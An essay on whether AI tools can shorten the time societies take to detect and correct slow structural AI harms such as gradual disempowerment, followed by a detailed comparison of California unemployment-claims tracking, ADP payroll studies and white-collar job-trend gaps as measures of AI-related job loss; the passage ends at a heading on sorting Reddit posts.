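# Can AI help society detect and correct AI harms faster?

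## The claim that AI can speed up society's correction of AI harms

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm a society through many actors' ordinary use of it. This structural harm tends to build up over months or years, with no single disaster to force a response. Most discussion of AI risk instead concerns accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, or misuse, such as a criminal's faked video. Since 2025, several writers have argued that AI itself could help societies notice structural harm sooner, work out what to do about it and agree on a remedy. Others worry that correction would then depend on the systems and companies that need correcting.

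The structural view of AI risk goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). It points out that people who think in terms of accidents and misuse look only at the last link in a causal chain, such as a careless engineer or a person with bad intentions. Changing that one agent's behaviour mostly removes the harm in those cases, but leaves a structural risk about the same. The paper suggests that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. Its historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one reading of 1914, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) developed the idea further with tools from the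 study of complex systems.

Such a harm can arise when a public agency invites comments on a proposed rule. The agency relies, mostly without having planned to, on comments taking effort to write. Sending hundreds of comments, applications or legal filings was always possible, but it took time, money or labour. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that AI can make this easy enough to overwhelm institutions that expect input on a human scale. Each person who sends ten AI-written applications instead of one is behaving sensibly, and the AI models do what their users ask. Stopping any one user would not solve the problem. At first, the agency's staff see only a longer queue, which could have many causes.

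*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a somewhat similar pattern. Among AI conversations that users had rated, the share with signs that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality rose markedly from June 2025, while signs that users had acted on such distortions rose more slowly. Observers can't tell from a curve like that on which day they should become alarmed.

### Gradual disempowerment

The largest harm of this kind that researchers have described is gradual disempowerment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term for a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI system that schemes for power. In the extreme case, people permanently lose any meaningful ability to command resources or affect outcomes.

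Their reasoning starts from why large social systems serve people tolerably well today. One reason is that people deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems depend on people, since firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through human minds. If AI does the work, that dependence weakens, and so does people's deliberate influence. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, as is often the case in states that live on oil revenue. The systems also affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on shaping law and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers.

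People's loss of influence over the economy may be hard to notice in time, because the usual measures may look good throughout. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which output grows quickly and most people are comfortable, while people's share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. Growth statistics would not show that decline.

### Correction as a loop

Correction here means noticing a harm, deciding what to do about it and changing course enough to stop or reverse it. It has four stages:

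- **Detection:** someone, or some instrument, registers that a thing has changed for the worse.
- **Analysis:** people establish the cause and work out which remedies might help.
- **Decision:** those with the authority to act settle on a remedy.
- **Action:** they put it into effect, to a degree that alters the harm.

The correction delay is the time from the start of the harm to effective action. The stages form a loop, because somebody then has to check whether the remedy worked. In the agency's case, staff notice the queue and find out whether it was caused by AI-written submissions or by an unusually controversial rule. Senior officials choose between a fee, an identity check and automatic sorting. Once the measure is running, staff return to the detection stage, because they need to know whether it has shut out genuine commenters as well as AI-written submissions.

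This division has precedents. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle of three steps: identifying and assessing risks, identifying and assessing responses, and implementing a response and measuring its effect. The paper notes that writers on climate change use similar cycles. Separating decision from analysis is useful because they are slowed by different things. Analysis requires information and thought, while a decision requires consent, often from people who stand to lose by it.

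Any of the stages can cause long delays. Bernardi and colleagues observe that AI's part in causing a harm is often far more indirect and diffuse than tobacco's part in causing disease, which makes detection and analysis slow. With tobacco, most of the delay came after the analysis, as societies took decades to bring in measures against smoking after its effects were widely understood.

### The hopeful argument

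Proponents of the hopeful view do not usually set it out as a formal argument. To work, though, it needs five premises:

1. Delay makes a harm worse, or harder to undo.
2. AI can shorten detection.
3. AI can shorten analysis and decision.
4. When people know sooner, they act sooner.
5. The AI tools stay reliable when AI is the thing that is going wrong.

The fullest statement of this claim is *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its premise is that people handle new challenges better if they see them coming and have good ideas about what to do. It divides the task into identifying challenges and strategies, coordinating on the strategies, and implementing them, which is close to the loop above. For the early stages of correction, it proposes AI that forecasts and checks facts. For the stage at which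 people have to agree, it proposes AI that helps parties negotiate and verifies that they keep their promises. Forethought also urges people to build such tools early and not wait for the market. It concedes that market forces will produce most valuable applications soon after these become feasible, so a deliberate push might gain only weeks or months in some cases, but it thinks that even this could matter a good deal.

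Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) narrows the case to awareness, with proposals for forecasts on demand, automated scenario planning and automated analysis of public information. AI progress may become too fast for people to follow unaided, and better awareness could help them steer away from slow structural harms such as gradual disempowerment, "which without awareness are very difficult to notice and stop". The paper also argues that if many people can get similar analyses, it becomes harder for anyone to manipulate the story or to exploit knowing more than others do. This matters for making decisions as well as detecting harms, since a group agrees more easily when its members know that they are looking at the same facts. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* adds that both good and bad collective reasoning may be self-reinforcing.

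*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes a similar argument but gives more attention to how badly people do without help. Its examples are institutions that ignored climate scientists for decades and responded poorly to early warnings about COVID-19. 80,000 Hours expects AI to compress decisions that once took years into months. It also sees a danger in waiting for the tools to appear, because the technology behind the mRNA vaccines worked by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The examples are an odd fit for the argument, however. Climate scientists had already detected and analysed the problem, but institutions failed to act on what was known, and faster monitoring would not obviously have fixed that.

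Raymond Douglas, a lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, is a more surprising supporter. *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* (2025) argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people cause it themselves, it will be because they reasoned and coordinated too poorly. Douglas suggests that there may be a level of collective competence above which a society can keep solving its problems as they arise, and that AI might raise societies to it. Douglas acknowledges that this level could be very high, that adoption could be hardest where it matters most, in international coordination and democratic oversight, and that the plan fails if AI progress is really fast.

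Working systems exist for detecting AI harms, but there is very little evidence for the argument as a whole. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes one system that automatically sorts social media posts about AI, and argues that this can reveal emerging harms substantially faster than commissioned user research. The Forethought papers are design proposals, and nobody has yet measured a society's correction delay with and without AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make societies resilient to AI harms, a wider category, as uneven and largely untested.

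### What its proponents concede

Forethought writes that its own tools are double-edged and could empower "unsavoury actors as much as or more than society at large". People could use good forecasts and scenarios to plan ways to profit at others' expense. If the tools give better answers to those who spend more on computing, the richest users will get the best answers and may use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought had already warned in its 2025 paper that small cliques could use coordination tools to gain power and keep it. Its best guess is that the overall effect will be positive, provided that many people have access, but it describes this as a judgement call worth revisiting.

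80,000 Hours gives a reason for leaning the same way. It guesses that malicious actors are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding, failing to foresee consequences or failing to find a deal that suits everyone. If so, tools that help with these problems should prevent more harm than they enable. This argument is plausible for blunders but weaker for structural harm, where people may understand their own situation and still add to the problem, as the person who sends ten applications does. In those cases, the tools would have to help by improving coordination, since better individual foresight would do little.

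A reader of Douglas's post objected that someone who heard in 1980 about the coming internet would have expected it to greatly improve coordination and decision-making, but it made things both better and worse. Douglas agreed that today's models will do the same by default, but saw some reason to hope for a better outcome this time. Heads of AI companies worry about extinction, whereas heads of social media companies never had to worry about their products in that way. Power over AI also sits in few hands, so it may be easier to steer. This concentration troubles critics, because the few companies that can steer AI can also steer the warnings it gives.

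### The opposing worry

Kulveit and colleagues raise the strongest doubt about whether the tools are reliable. They describe a state in which AI has taken over much of administration, security and justice. Such a state may seem to work very well, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. But while citizens and oversight boards can question a human official, they may find AI decisions too complex to review meaningfully. Any review that does happen, they write, "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". Bernardi and colleagues describe the same growing dependence in auditing, where people come to rely on AI auditors as AI systems produce work and audit trails that people struggle to check alone.

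The agency flooded with comments might use an AI system to sort them, and someone might then suspect that the system is discarding genuine comments from people who write awkwardly. The staff cannot read a million comments, so they could ask a second AI system to check the first, and a third if they doubt the second. But they could also read a few hundred discarded comments chosen at random, which would be enough to reveal a gross bias. This kind of check is a fallback, meaning a way of measuring or deciding that still works if people switch the AI off or stop trusting it. Much of the disagreement between the hopeful and the worried is about whether people have a fallback when AI systems are checking other AI systems, and whether anyone has kept it usable. Sampling comments is easy, but it is much less clear what one would sample to answer a question like "how much say do people still have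 over the economy?"

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that knowing about a harm leads people to act on it. They argue that people would not necessarily notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Any remedy that limits AI gives up some value, and the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it. A country that holds back may fall behind one that does not. A better-informed public would face the same pressures. They conclude by warning that the process may subvert the mechanisms by which societies usually correct their course, and cause harms that people cannot easily recognise in advance.

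Even so, the two camps disagree less than it seems. The worried writers do not object to using AI as a tool, but they doubt that it can do as much as the hopeful argument requires. Kulveit and colleagues want early-warning indicators, including AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They also recommend investing in forecasting tools. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that commanders using military AI might not detect a slow loss of control until they have ceded authority, and that methods akin to time-series forecasting might detect it sooner.

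### What a shorter delay is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the premise that delay makes things worse, and on what else AI does in the meantime. If a harm doubles in size every d months until someone acts effectively, then after a correction delay of T months it has grown to 2^(T/d) times its original size. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real harm.

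Let detection take 12 months, analysis 6, decision 12 and action 6, and let the harm double every 12 months.

| Case (illustrative numbers) | Delay T, months | Doubling time d, months | Growth before effective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 12 + 6 + 12 + 6 = 36 | 12 | 8-fold |
| AI removes the detection delay only | 0 + 6 + 12 + 6 = 24 | 12 | 4-fold |
| AI halves detection, analysis and decision | 6 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 21 | 12 | 3.4-fold |
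| AI halves those three stages and also the doubling time | 21 | 6 | 11.3-fold |

In this model, even if a perfect monitor raises the alarm on the first day, the harm still grows 4-fold while people argue about it. Halving three stages reduces the harm slightly more than eliminating one. Each month saved shrinks the final harm by about 6 per cent, whichever stage it comes from, so the best place to save time is the stage that takes longest. That stage can change as others get shorter. Action takes a sixth of the original delay, but more than a quarter of what remains once AI has halved the other stages.

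In the last row, AI has cut the delay from 36 months to 21, but the harm ends up larger than it was without AI's help. The size of the harm depends on the ratio of T to d. A delay of 21 months is 58 per cent of the old one, so the harm ends up smaller only if the doubling time stays above 7 months, which is 58 per cent of its old value. Faster growth also makes early warning less useful. A monitor sensitive enough to spot a harm at half the usual size gives one doubling time of extra notice, which is 12 months when the harm doubles yearly and 6 months when it doubles twice a year.

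Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives reasons to take that row seriously. It describes an "asymmetric acceleration" in which technology speeds up but human thought, conversation, learning and the fixed schedules of many institutions do not. It compares this to living through all the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The paper says AI advisers might help significantly, but the speed of human thought and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly good decisions could be made. In the terms of the table, d falls, but the decision and action stages hardly change.

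The tools could still be useful. If AI halves the doubling time whether or not anyone builds tools for correction, they should be compared with a society that faces the faster harm with its old 36-month delay, where the harm grows 64-fold. Growth of 11.3-fold is much better than that, though still worse than the 8-fold growth that would occur if AI had not sped up the harm. A proponent who says the tools help and a critic who says AI has left society worse at correcting harm could both be right.

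The two would truly conflict if building the tools sped up the harm. 80,000 Hours replies that work on such tools adds very little to the billions already going into AI, and that builders can favour safer applications, such as fact-checking, over ones that feed directly into planning or persuasion. This seems right for the careers of a few hundred people. It would need another look if governments and companies adopted the tools on a large scale, because that would also hand more decisions to AI.

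The doubling model overstates the case for speed in some respects. Real harms level off, since job losses, for instance, cannot exceed the number of jobs. Some harms also shrink without a planned response. Bernardi and colleagues note that some adaptation happens spontaneously, as when pedestrians became more careful around cars. The model also leaves out false alarms, but a society that acts on every early signal will sometimes disrupt useful activity to stop a harm that doesn't exist. If harms grow steadily instead of doubling, the numbers are smaller but their order is the same. A harm that grows by its initial size every year reaches 4 times that size in 36 months and 2.75 times in 21 months. At twice that growth rate, it reaches 4.5 times its initial size in 21 months.

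### Harms with a deadline

Some harms may get worse only up to a point, after which nobody can undo them. Correcting such a harm faster helps only if the correction then comes before that point. Suppose a harm becomes irreversible at month 30. A correction delay of 36 months is too long, but 21 months is short enough, and so are the 24 months that remain if AI removes only the detection delay. If the harm instead becomes irreversible at month 20, cutting the delay from 36 to 21 months is not enough. The cut is also unnecessary if the harm becomes irreversible at month 40, because a 36-month delay is already short enough.

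Small gains in speed look most valuable in cases like this, and much of Forethought's argument for building tools early rests on such cases. In its 2025 paper, Forethought stresses that a modest speed-up could make a capability that reduces a risk arrive before the one that creates it, rather than after. 80,000 Hours gives the example of verification tools arriving a few months sooner, in time for AI developers to settle safety commitments before they build dangerous systems. Speed may also matter for slow harms. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that a major disruption of the labour market, if not addressed, could lead to mass discontent and instability, which would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation.

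Nobody knows when the point of no return will come. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised as an open research question. When the date is uncertain, each month cut from the delay can lower the chance of acting too late. If the point of no return is equally likely to fall at any time between month 12 and month 48, a society with a 36-month delay has a two-thirds chance of acting too late, and one with a 21-month delay has a one-quarter chance. If AI also makes the range earlier, between month 6 and month 24, the chance rises to five in six for the society with the shorter delay, and the one with the longer delay always acts too late.

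## Tracking AI's effects on jobs as they happen

Governments have counted job losses for decades, so employment is a convenient area for testing whether AI can speed up detection. Detection means establishing that a known kind of harm has begun, for instance that people in jobs AI could do are losing work more often than before. Showing that AI caused the harm is attribution, which belongs to the analysis stage and is much harder. No existing dataset can definitively show whether AI caused a particular job loss, according to the California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026). A government may therefore learn early that programmers and copy editors are losing work more often, without knowing whether the cause is AI, interest rates or the end of a hiring boom.

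### How the California tracker works

In June 2026, California became the first US state to track unemployment claims by AI exposure. The state's Employment Development Department, which runs unemployment insurance, supplies the records, and the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, does the calculations. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) presents the method and the first results.

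Someone who loses a job in California and applies for benefits picks their old occupation from a list. The California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* gives that occupation a score for AI exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could do or that people already use AI for. It sorts each month's claims into high, moderate and low exposure and compares how the three groups change. The paper acknowledges that the occupations are self-reported and unverified.

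The tracker uses two exposure scores. The first measures AI's potential to speed up an occupation's tasks, and was published in *Science* in 2024 by Eloundou and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and universities. They assessed whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 if it could not. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the more important ones. The technical appendix by Hyman and colleagues gives the example of a casino cashier with three equally important tasks: recording sales (1), executing sales (0.5) and logging phone calls (0). The occupation's score is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

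The second score measures use. It draws on data from Anthropic about which tasks came up in conversations with its AI model, Claude, in December 2024 and January 2025. Hyman and colleagues divide each task's share of the conversations by the number of occupations that include the task, then add up the results for each occupation. In an invented example, 60 per cent of conversations are about recording sales, 30 per cent about executing them and 10 per cent about logging calls. Online merchants and casino cashiers share the first two tasks, and only the cashiers log calls. The cashiers then score 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 per cent and the merchants 30 + 15 = 45 per cent. The potential score ranks them in the opposite order, giving the merchants 1 and the cashiers 0.5. Across real occupations, the two scores are moderately correlated, at 0.55.

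The score for use is relative, so it is easy to misread. Computer programmers account for 6.16 per cent of Claude use and telephone operators for 0.00 per cent, although their potential scores are close, at 95 and 89.5 per cent. The telephone operators' score for use is weak evidence that they are safe from AI, since Claude's users lean heavily towards software development.

Matching scores to claims loses some detail. California's unemployment records use an older and coarser list of occupations than the scores do, so the tracker averages the scores of all the modern occupations under each old code, weighted towards those that employ more Californians. The code for "computing and account-recording occupations" covers statistical assistants, who score 0.89 for potential exposure, but also stock clerks, who score 0.18. The code's average is 0.53, and the tracker counts anything from 0.49 upwards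 as high exposure, so a stock clerk who files under this code counts as highly exposed.

That cut-off marks the top quarter of scores. The low group is the bottom quarter, with potential scores below 0.12, and includes heavy truck drivers and nursing assistants. For observed use, the cut-offs are 0.107 for the top quarter and 0.011 for the bottom quarter. Hyman and colleagues also tried stricter definitions of high exposure, up to the top 1 per cent, and found sharper spikes but the same overall trend. Using a newer version of Anthropic's data, from March 2026, did not change the statewide result.

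These checks support the choice of cut-off, but they don't fix the misclassification caused by the old codes. If a third of the people in the high group are really stock clerks or similar workers, and their claims stay flat, a 9 per cent rise among the truly exposed appears as a 6 per cent rise in the group. Such errors mostly make a real effect look smaller, so a flat line is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems.

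### What the claims show

Statewide, Hyman and colleagues found no evidence of a surge in claims from highly exposed occupations between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and May 2026. Claims from the three groups moved roughly in parallel. The high-exposure group's share of claims was slightly larger in 2023–2025 than in 2017–2019, at 30.3 per cent against 27.8 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. At current volumes, those 2.5 percentage points amount to about 4,000 claims a month. The share can also rise because fewer people in less exposed occupations, such as truck drivers, are losing their jobs.

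Some groups fared worse, including workers in highly exposed jobs who had a bachelor's degree. Their monthly claims rose by over 50 per cent, from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. By May 2026 claims had fallen to about 16,000, still above the November 2022 level. Part of the initial rise may be seasonal, because claims in California tend to peak in summer. Claims in this group also remained above their pre-pandemic levels, which is a more informative comparison. Claims rose less among graduates in jobs with low exposure.

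Claims from highly exposed jobs also rose by over 50 per cent in the San Francisco Bay Area and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. The timing is hard to explain by AI alone, because the average exposure score of Bay Area claimants began to climb several months before ChatGPT came out, when technology companies were starting to reverse their pandemic hiring. Hyman and colleagues accept that the early rise may have had less to do with AI, but argue that its persistence into 2026 indicates that AI played a role. That claim is stronger than their warning elsewhere in the report that the pattern "cannot be definitively attributed to AI".

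They found a similar rise in information and professional services, two industries with many technology jobs. Many of the same people probably appear in the figures for graduates, the Bay Area and these industries, so the three rises should not be read as separate warnings. For example, a laid-off software developer in San Francisco who has a degree and files a claim is counted in all three. The tracker also doesn't divide claims by the number of people employed, so an occupation that has grown will produce more claims even if each worker's risk of a layoff has not changed.

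The monthly updates since then have shown little change. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) gives figures up to October 2026, when the seasonally adjusted three-month average of claims from highly exposed jobs fell by 1.3 per cent to about 49,800. On the observed-use score, it fell by 2 per cent to about 64,500. The lab judged every monthly change from July to October to be within the normal range. Seasonal adjustment matters a good deal, since in September adjusted claims rose modestly while the unadjusted average on the potential score fell by 4.4 per cent.

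### A check against six announced layoffs

A flat line is informative only if AI-related job losses would have moved the tracker. To check this, Hyman and colleagues identified six large employers that had publicly announced AI-driven mass layoffs, with dates between March 2024 and April 2025. US employers must file a public notice before a mass layoff, so the researchers knew when each one was due. They counted the claims from each company's workers in the ten weeks before and after.

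Before the layoffs, workers from the six companies together filed about 100 claims a week, roughly what ordinary turnover would produce. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high in the following weeks. After an adjustment for normal turnover, roughly 58 per cent of the affected workers claimed within ten weeks, and a disproportionate share of the claims came from highly exposed occupations. This answers a reasonable objection to the approach, that well-paid office workers might not bother to claim.

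However, this only tests whether layoffs show up in the data, and the test was fairly easy because the researchers knew which companies to look at and when. They also had to rely largely on company statements and press coverage to link the layoffs to AI, and a company may prefer to attribute a layoff to its progress with AI rather than to weak sales. If a bank closed its software department because of a merger, unemployment claims would rise in the same way and in the same occupations.

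Such layoffs are harder to find in the statewide total. Workers in highly exposed occupations file about 50,000 claims a month. If 58 per cent of laid-off workers claim, it would take about 4,300 extra layoffs every month to raise that number by 5 per cent. The unadjusted average fell by nearly as much in September, and nobody treated that as unusual. A few thousand Californians could therefore be losing their jobs to AI each month without a noticeable rise in claims. Smaller increases in layoffs are easier to see in the figures for a single region or industry, but the claims are broken down by 14 regions, by 20 industries and in several other ways, so at least one figure will usually be rising by chance. The state has not set how large a rise must be to trigger a response.

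### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports different results, using payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. The three Stanford researchers first published their results in August 2025 and revised them a year later. They follow a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and sort occupations into fifths by AI exposure.

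Like the California researchers, they found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

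They then asked whether firms were dismissing young people or not hiring them, and found that a gap had opened in hiring. The rate at which young workers left their jobs had fallen since 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. That rate should have risen if AI were displacing young workers who already had jobs.

The 19 per cent figure should not be applied to the whole US economy. ADP's clients include relatively few very small firms, and the sample contains more highly exposed occupations than the country as a whole. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 2.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. In the ADP data it was 13.2 points over a comparable period. The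 two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations. Revisions to the survey's population weights may explain some of the difference. Firms outside the ADP sample may also be hiring some of the young people that firms in the sample no longer hire.

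### White-collar jobs missing from the trend

A third approach compares employment with its earlier growth trend instead of using exposure scores. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the organisation RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) attributes the gap to people employers never hired rather than to layoffs, and describes AI as one possible cause.

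The size of such a gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. Levanon's earlier estimate, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, covers finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. Employment in these industries grew by a steady 1.9 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019. Employment in 2026 is about 3 million jobs, or 8 per cent, below where that trend would have put it. If growth from the end of 2019 is assumed to be 1.4 per cent a year, half a point less, the gap shrinks to about 1.8 million. Levanon calls the 3 million figure an approximation and says that even a generous reduction would leave 2 million.

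The method also doesn't show what caused the losses, because a trend gap combines the effects of all the causes. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), a summary from February, attributed the losses in these industries to companies correcting their overhiring during the pandemic, streamlining their operations and automating more of the work, partly with AI.

### Why the results differ

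A hypothetical firm shows how all three results can be right. It employs 100 junior analysts. Each year 20 leave for better jobs, and it normally hires 20 replacements. One year it gives some of the work to AI and hires only 5, which leaves it with 85. Its payroll records show 15 per cent fewer junior analysts, but it has dismissed nobody, so it has added nothing to unemployment claims. The 15 graduates it would otherwise have hired can't claim unemployment insurance for a job they never had, and they may be living with their parents or working in a café.

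| Measure | What it counts | Reflects people never hired? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California claims | Applications for benefits after a layoff | No | No surge statewide to May 2026; normal monthly changes to October |
| ADP payroll records | Full-time employees at a fixed set of firms | Yes, as lower headcount | 19% shortfall for ages 22–25 in exposed jobs by June 2026 |
| Gap from the white-collar trend | White-collar jobs, compared with pre-pandemic growth | Yes, as missing jobs | 1.5 million jobs missing in November 2026 |

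The claims data are weakest for young workers, the group in which the Stanford researchers found the largest effect. Young workers are less likely to file a claim even after a layoff, because many have not worked long enough or earned enough to qualify, or do not know that they can claim. Hyman and colleagues were therefore not surprised that claims did not rise disproportionately among the young. The tracker's charts omit claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are so few that the line would be mostly noise, but the figures are available to download. The tracker also misses the self-employed, people who find another job quickly and people who stop looking for one.

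The claims data have an advantage over the payroll data, because an unemployment claim is direct evidence that someone has lost a job and needs support, whereas payroll records from a fixed set of firms cannot show whether the graduates found work elsewhere. The two sources also disagree about the role of layoffs, and the age gap does not fully explain why. Hyman and colleagues argue from the rise in claims among graduates and in the Bay Area that part of the fall in headcount comes from layoffs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that reduced hiring accounts for it. However, the claims result is mostly about older Californians, and the payroll result is about workers aged 22 to 25 across the country. Both could be true if technology companies laid off experienced staff while employers elsewhere only stopped recruiting.

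The three measures provide little information about job gains. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* points out that such data can miss jobs that emerge from new technologies. A government that tracks only existing occupations could mistake a shift between kinds of work for a loss of jobs.

### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused, but they give several reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. It remains when they exclude technology firms or computer occupations, and when they control for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates or how easily it can be done from home. The gap also depends on how people use AI. Using Anthropic's data, they separated occupations in which people mostly have Claude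 do tasks for them from those in which people mostly work with Claude on tasks. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but did not show a similar decline in the second, a pattern that higher interest rates would not obviously produce.

Education is the most serious difficulty. When the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, halves from 18 percentage points to 9. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on why graduate jobs are doing badly. Generative AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so a high share of graduates may be another sign of exposure. In that case, the control removes part of AI's real effect and 18 is closer. But if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 is closer.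 The data can't easily separate the two explanations, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, so the exposed graduate jobs have almost no comparison group.

Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, which makes their later decline harder to interpret. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom, and were complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 took relative employment well below its starting level, which a return to normal would not explain. This seems to me the best evidence that something lasting has changed.

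Researchers disagree about the role of remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for working from home, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford. The Stanford team followed the same procedure as closely as it could with ADP payroll data and still found a link. It would help most to know whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that stopped hiring, but neither group can observe this. ADP's records hide each firm's identity, so the Stanford researchers cannot match them to information about who uses AI. Even if they could, a difference in hiring might reflect other differences between firms that adopt AI and those that don't.

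California's data are inconclusive. Hyman and colleagues compared AI-exposed workers in the Bay Area with those elsewhere in the state, and consider the lasting difference between them some of their strongest evidence. But they could not calculate a margin of error because they had only one figure per group each month, and they describe the exercise as accounting. Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026) also reports that experts advise decision-makers to use such data cautiously.

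This uncertainty matters more for some remedies than for others. Unemployment benefits help a laid-off programmer whatever the cause. But if high interest rates explain the shortage of junior jobs, hiring should recover when rates fall, and a government could reasonably extend support and wait. If AI explains it, waiting would make things worse, and retraining people as bookkeepers, who score 0.80 for potential exposure to AI, would be a poor use of money.

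### How much of the speed comes from AI

Most of the speed in these examples comes from using records that states keep to pay benefits and firms keep to pay wages, and analysts could have achieved it with a database and a spreadsheet. California published its October claims on 12 November, less than two weeks after the month ended. The Stanford researchers published payroll results for June in mid-August, when the American Community Survey data available to them ended in 2024. The government's monthly Current Population Survey is quicker, but its sample is too small to track 22-year-olds in particular occupations.

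Language models helped produce the exposure scores. Hyman and colleagues explain in their appendix that, for the potential score, human annotators judged whether a model could halve the time for each task, and ChatGPT judged the same tasks independently. The final label followed the majority, and ChatGPT's answer broke ties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a version based on GPT-4's ratings, and their comparison of ways of using AI relies on Claude's classification of its own conversations. Both projects therefore depend partly on AI models' judgements about AI, as well as on research and data from the companies that make the models.

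This saved people from rating 19,265 tasks by hand, but it has little effect on the monthly delay, because the potential score dates from 2024 and does not change when new claims arrive. Much of the evidence would hold even if GPT-4 had rated the tasks badly, because the Stanford result does not depend on GPT-4. The Stanford researchers repeated their analysis with five other measures of exposure, some of which predate ChatGPT, and found on each that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth had fallen by between 10 and 13 per cent.

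The longer delay came before anyone looked. Employment growth for young workers began to lag behind that of older workers at the start of 2023, but the Stanford researchers first documented the gap in exposed jobs in August 2025, over two and a half years later. A monthly dashboard like the one they now run, announced in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), could have shortened that delay, though probably not by the full two and a half years. In early 2023, a careful reader would have seen exposed occupations continuing to slide after a pandemic boom, and could reasonably have expected the slide to stop.

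AI might help more with the occupation codes. About 30 per cent of the ADP sample has no job title, and California puts stock clerks and statistical assistants in the same category. If claimants could describe their old job in a sentence, a language model could probably assign a much finer code within seconds, and staff could check a random sample by hand. Separating jobs that are now grouped together would let smaller changes show up sooner, though it wouldn't help track the effects on graduates who have never had a job.

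## Finding new harms in news and user reports

California's tracker and the payroll studies started from a harm that economists already expected and from records that could measure it. Discovering a new kind of harm means noticing it before anyone has built an indicator for it. For example, before companies began retiring chatbots that people had grown attached to, no statistical office had a reason to count people grieving for one. To find such harms, analysts have to read what people write and look for complaints that fit no existing category. Language models can do that reading for little money, so AI could contribute more to discovering harms than to counting unemployment claims.

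Karine Gentelet argued in *Needed* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) that planned AI rules in Europe, Canada and the United States guarded against threats officials had anticipated but included no early warning system for what citizens were actually experiencing.

### Sorting 5.7 million Reddit posts

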